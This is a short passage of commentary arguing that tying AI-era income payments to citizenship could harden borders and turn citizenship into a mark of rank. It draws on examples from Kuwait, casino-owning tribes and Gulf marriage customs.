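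Tying payments to citizenship would probably have the largest effect. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without advanced AI of their own could lose most of their economic and political influence. A citizen of a country rich in AI might then receive a comfortable income for life, while an equally able person across the border would receive nothing and have no job to migrate for. Citizenship is already a mark of rank in Kuwait, and some tribes that own casinos have fought bitterly over membership. Larger payments would give existing citizens more reason to keep others out, and might make a suitor's passport matter as much as lineage now does in some Gulf marriages.
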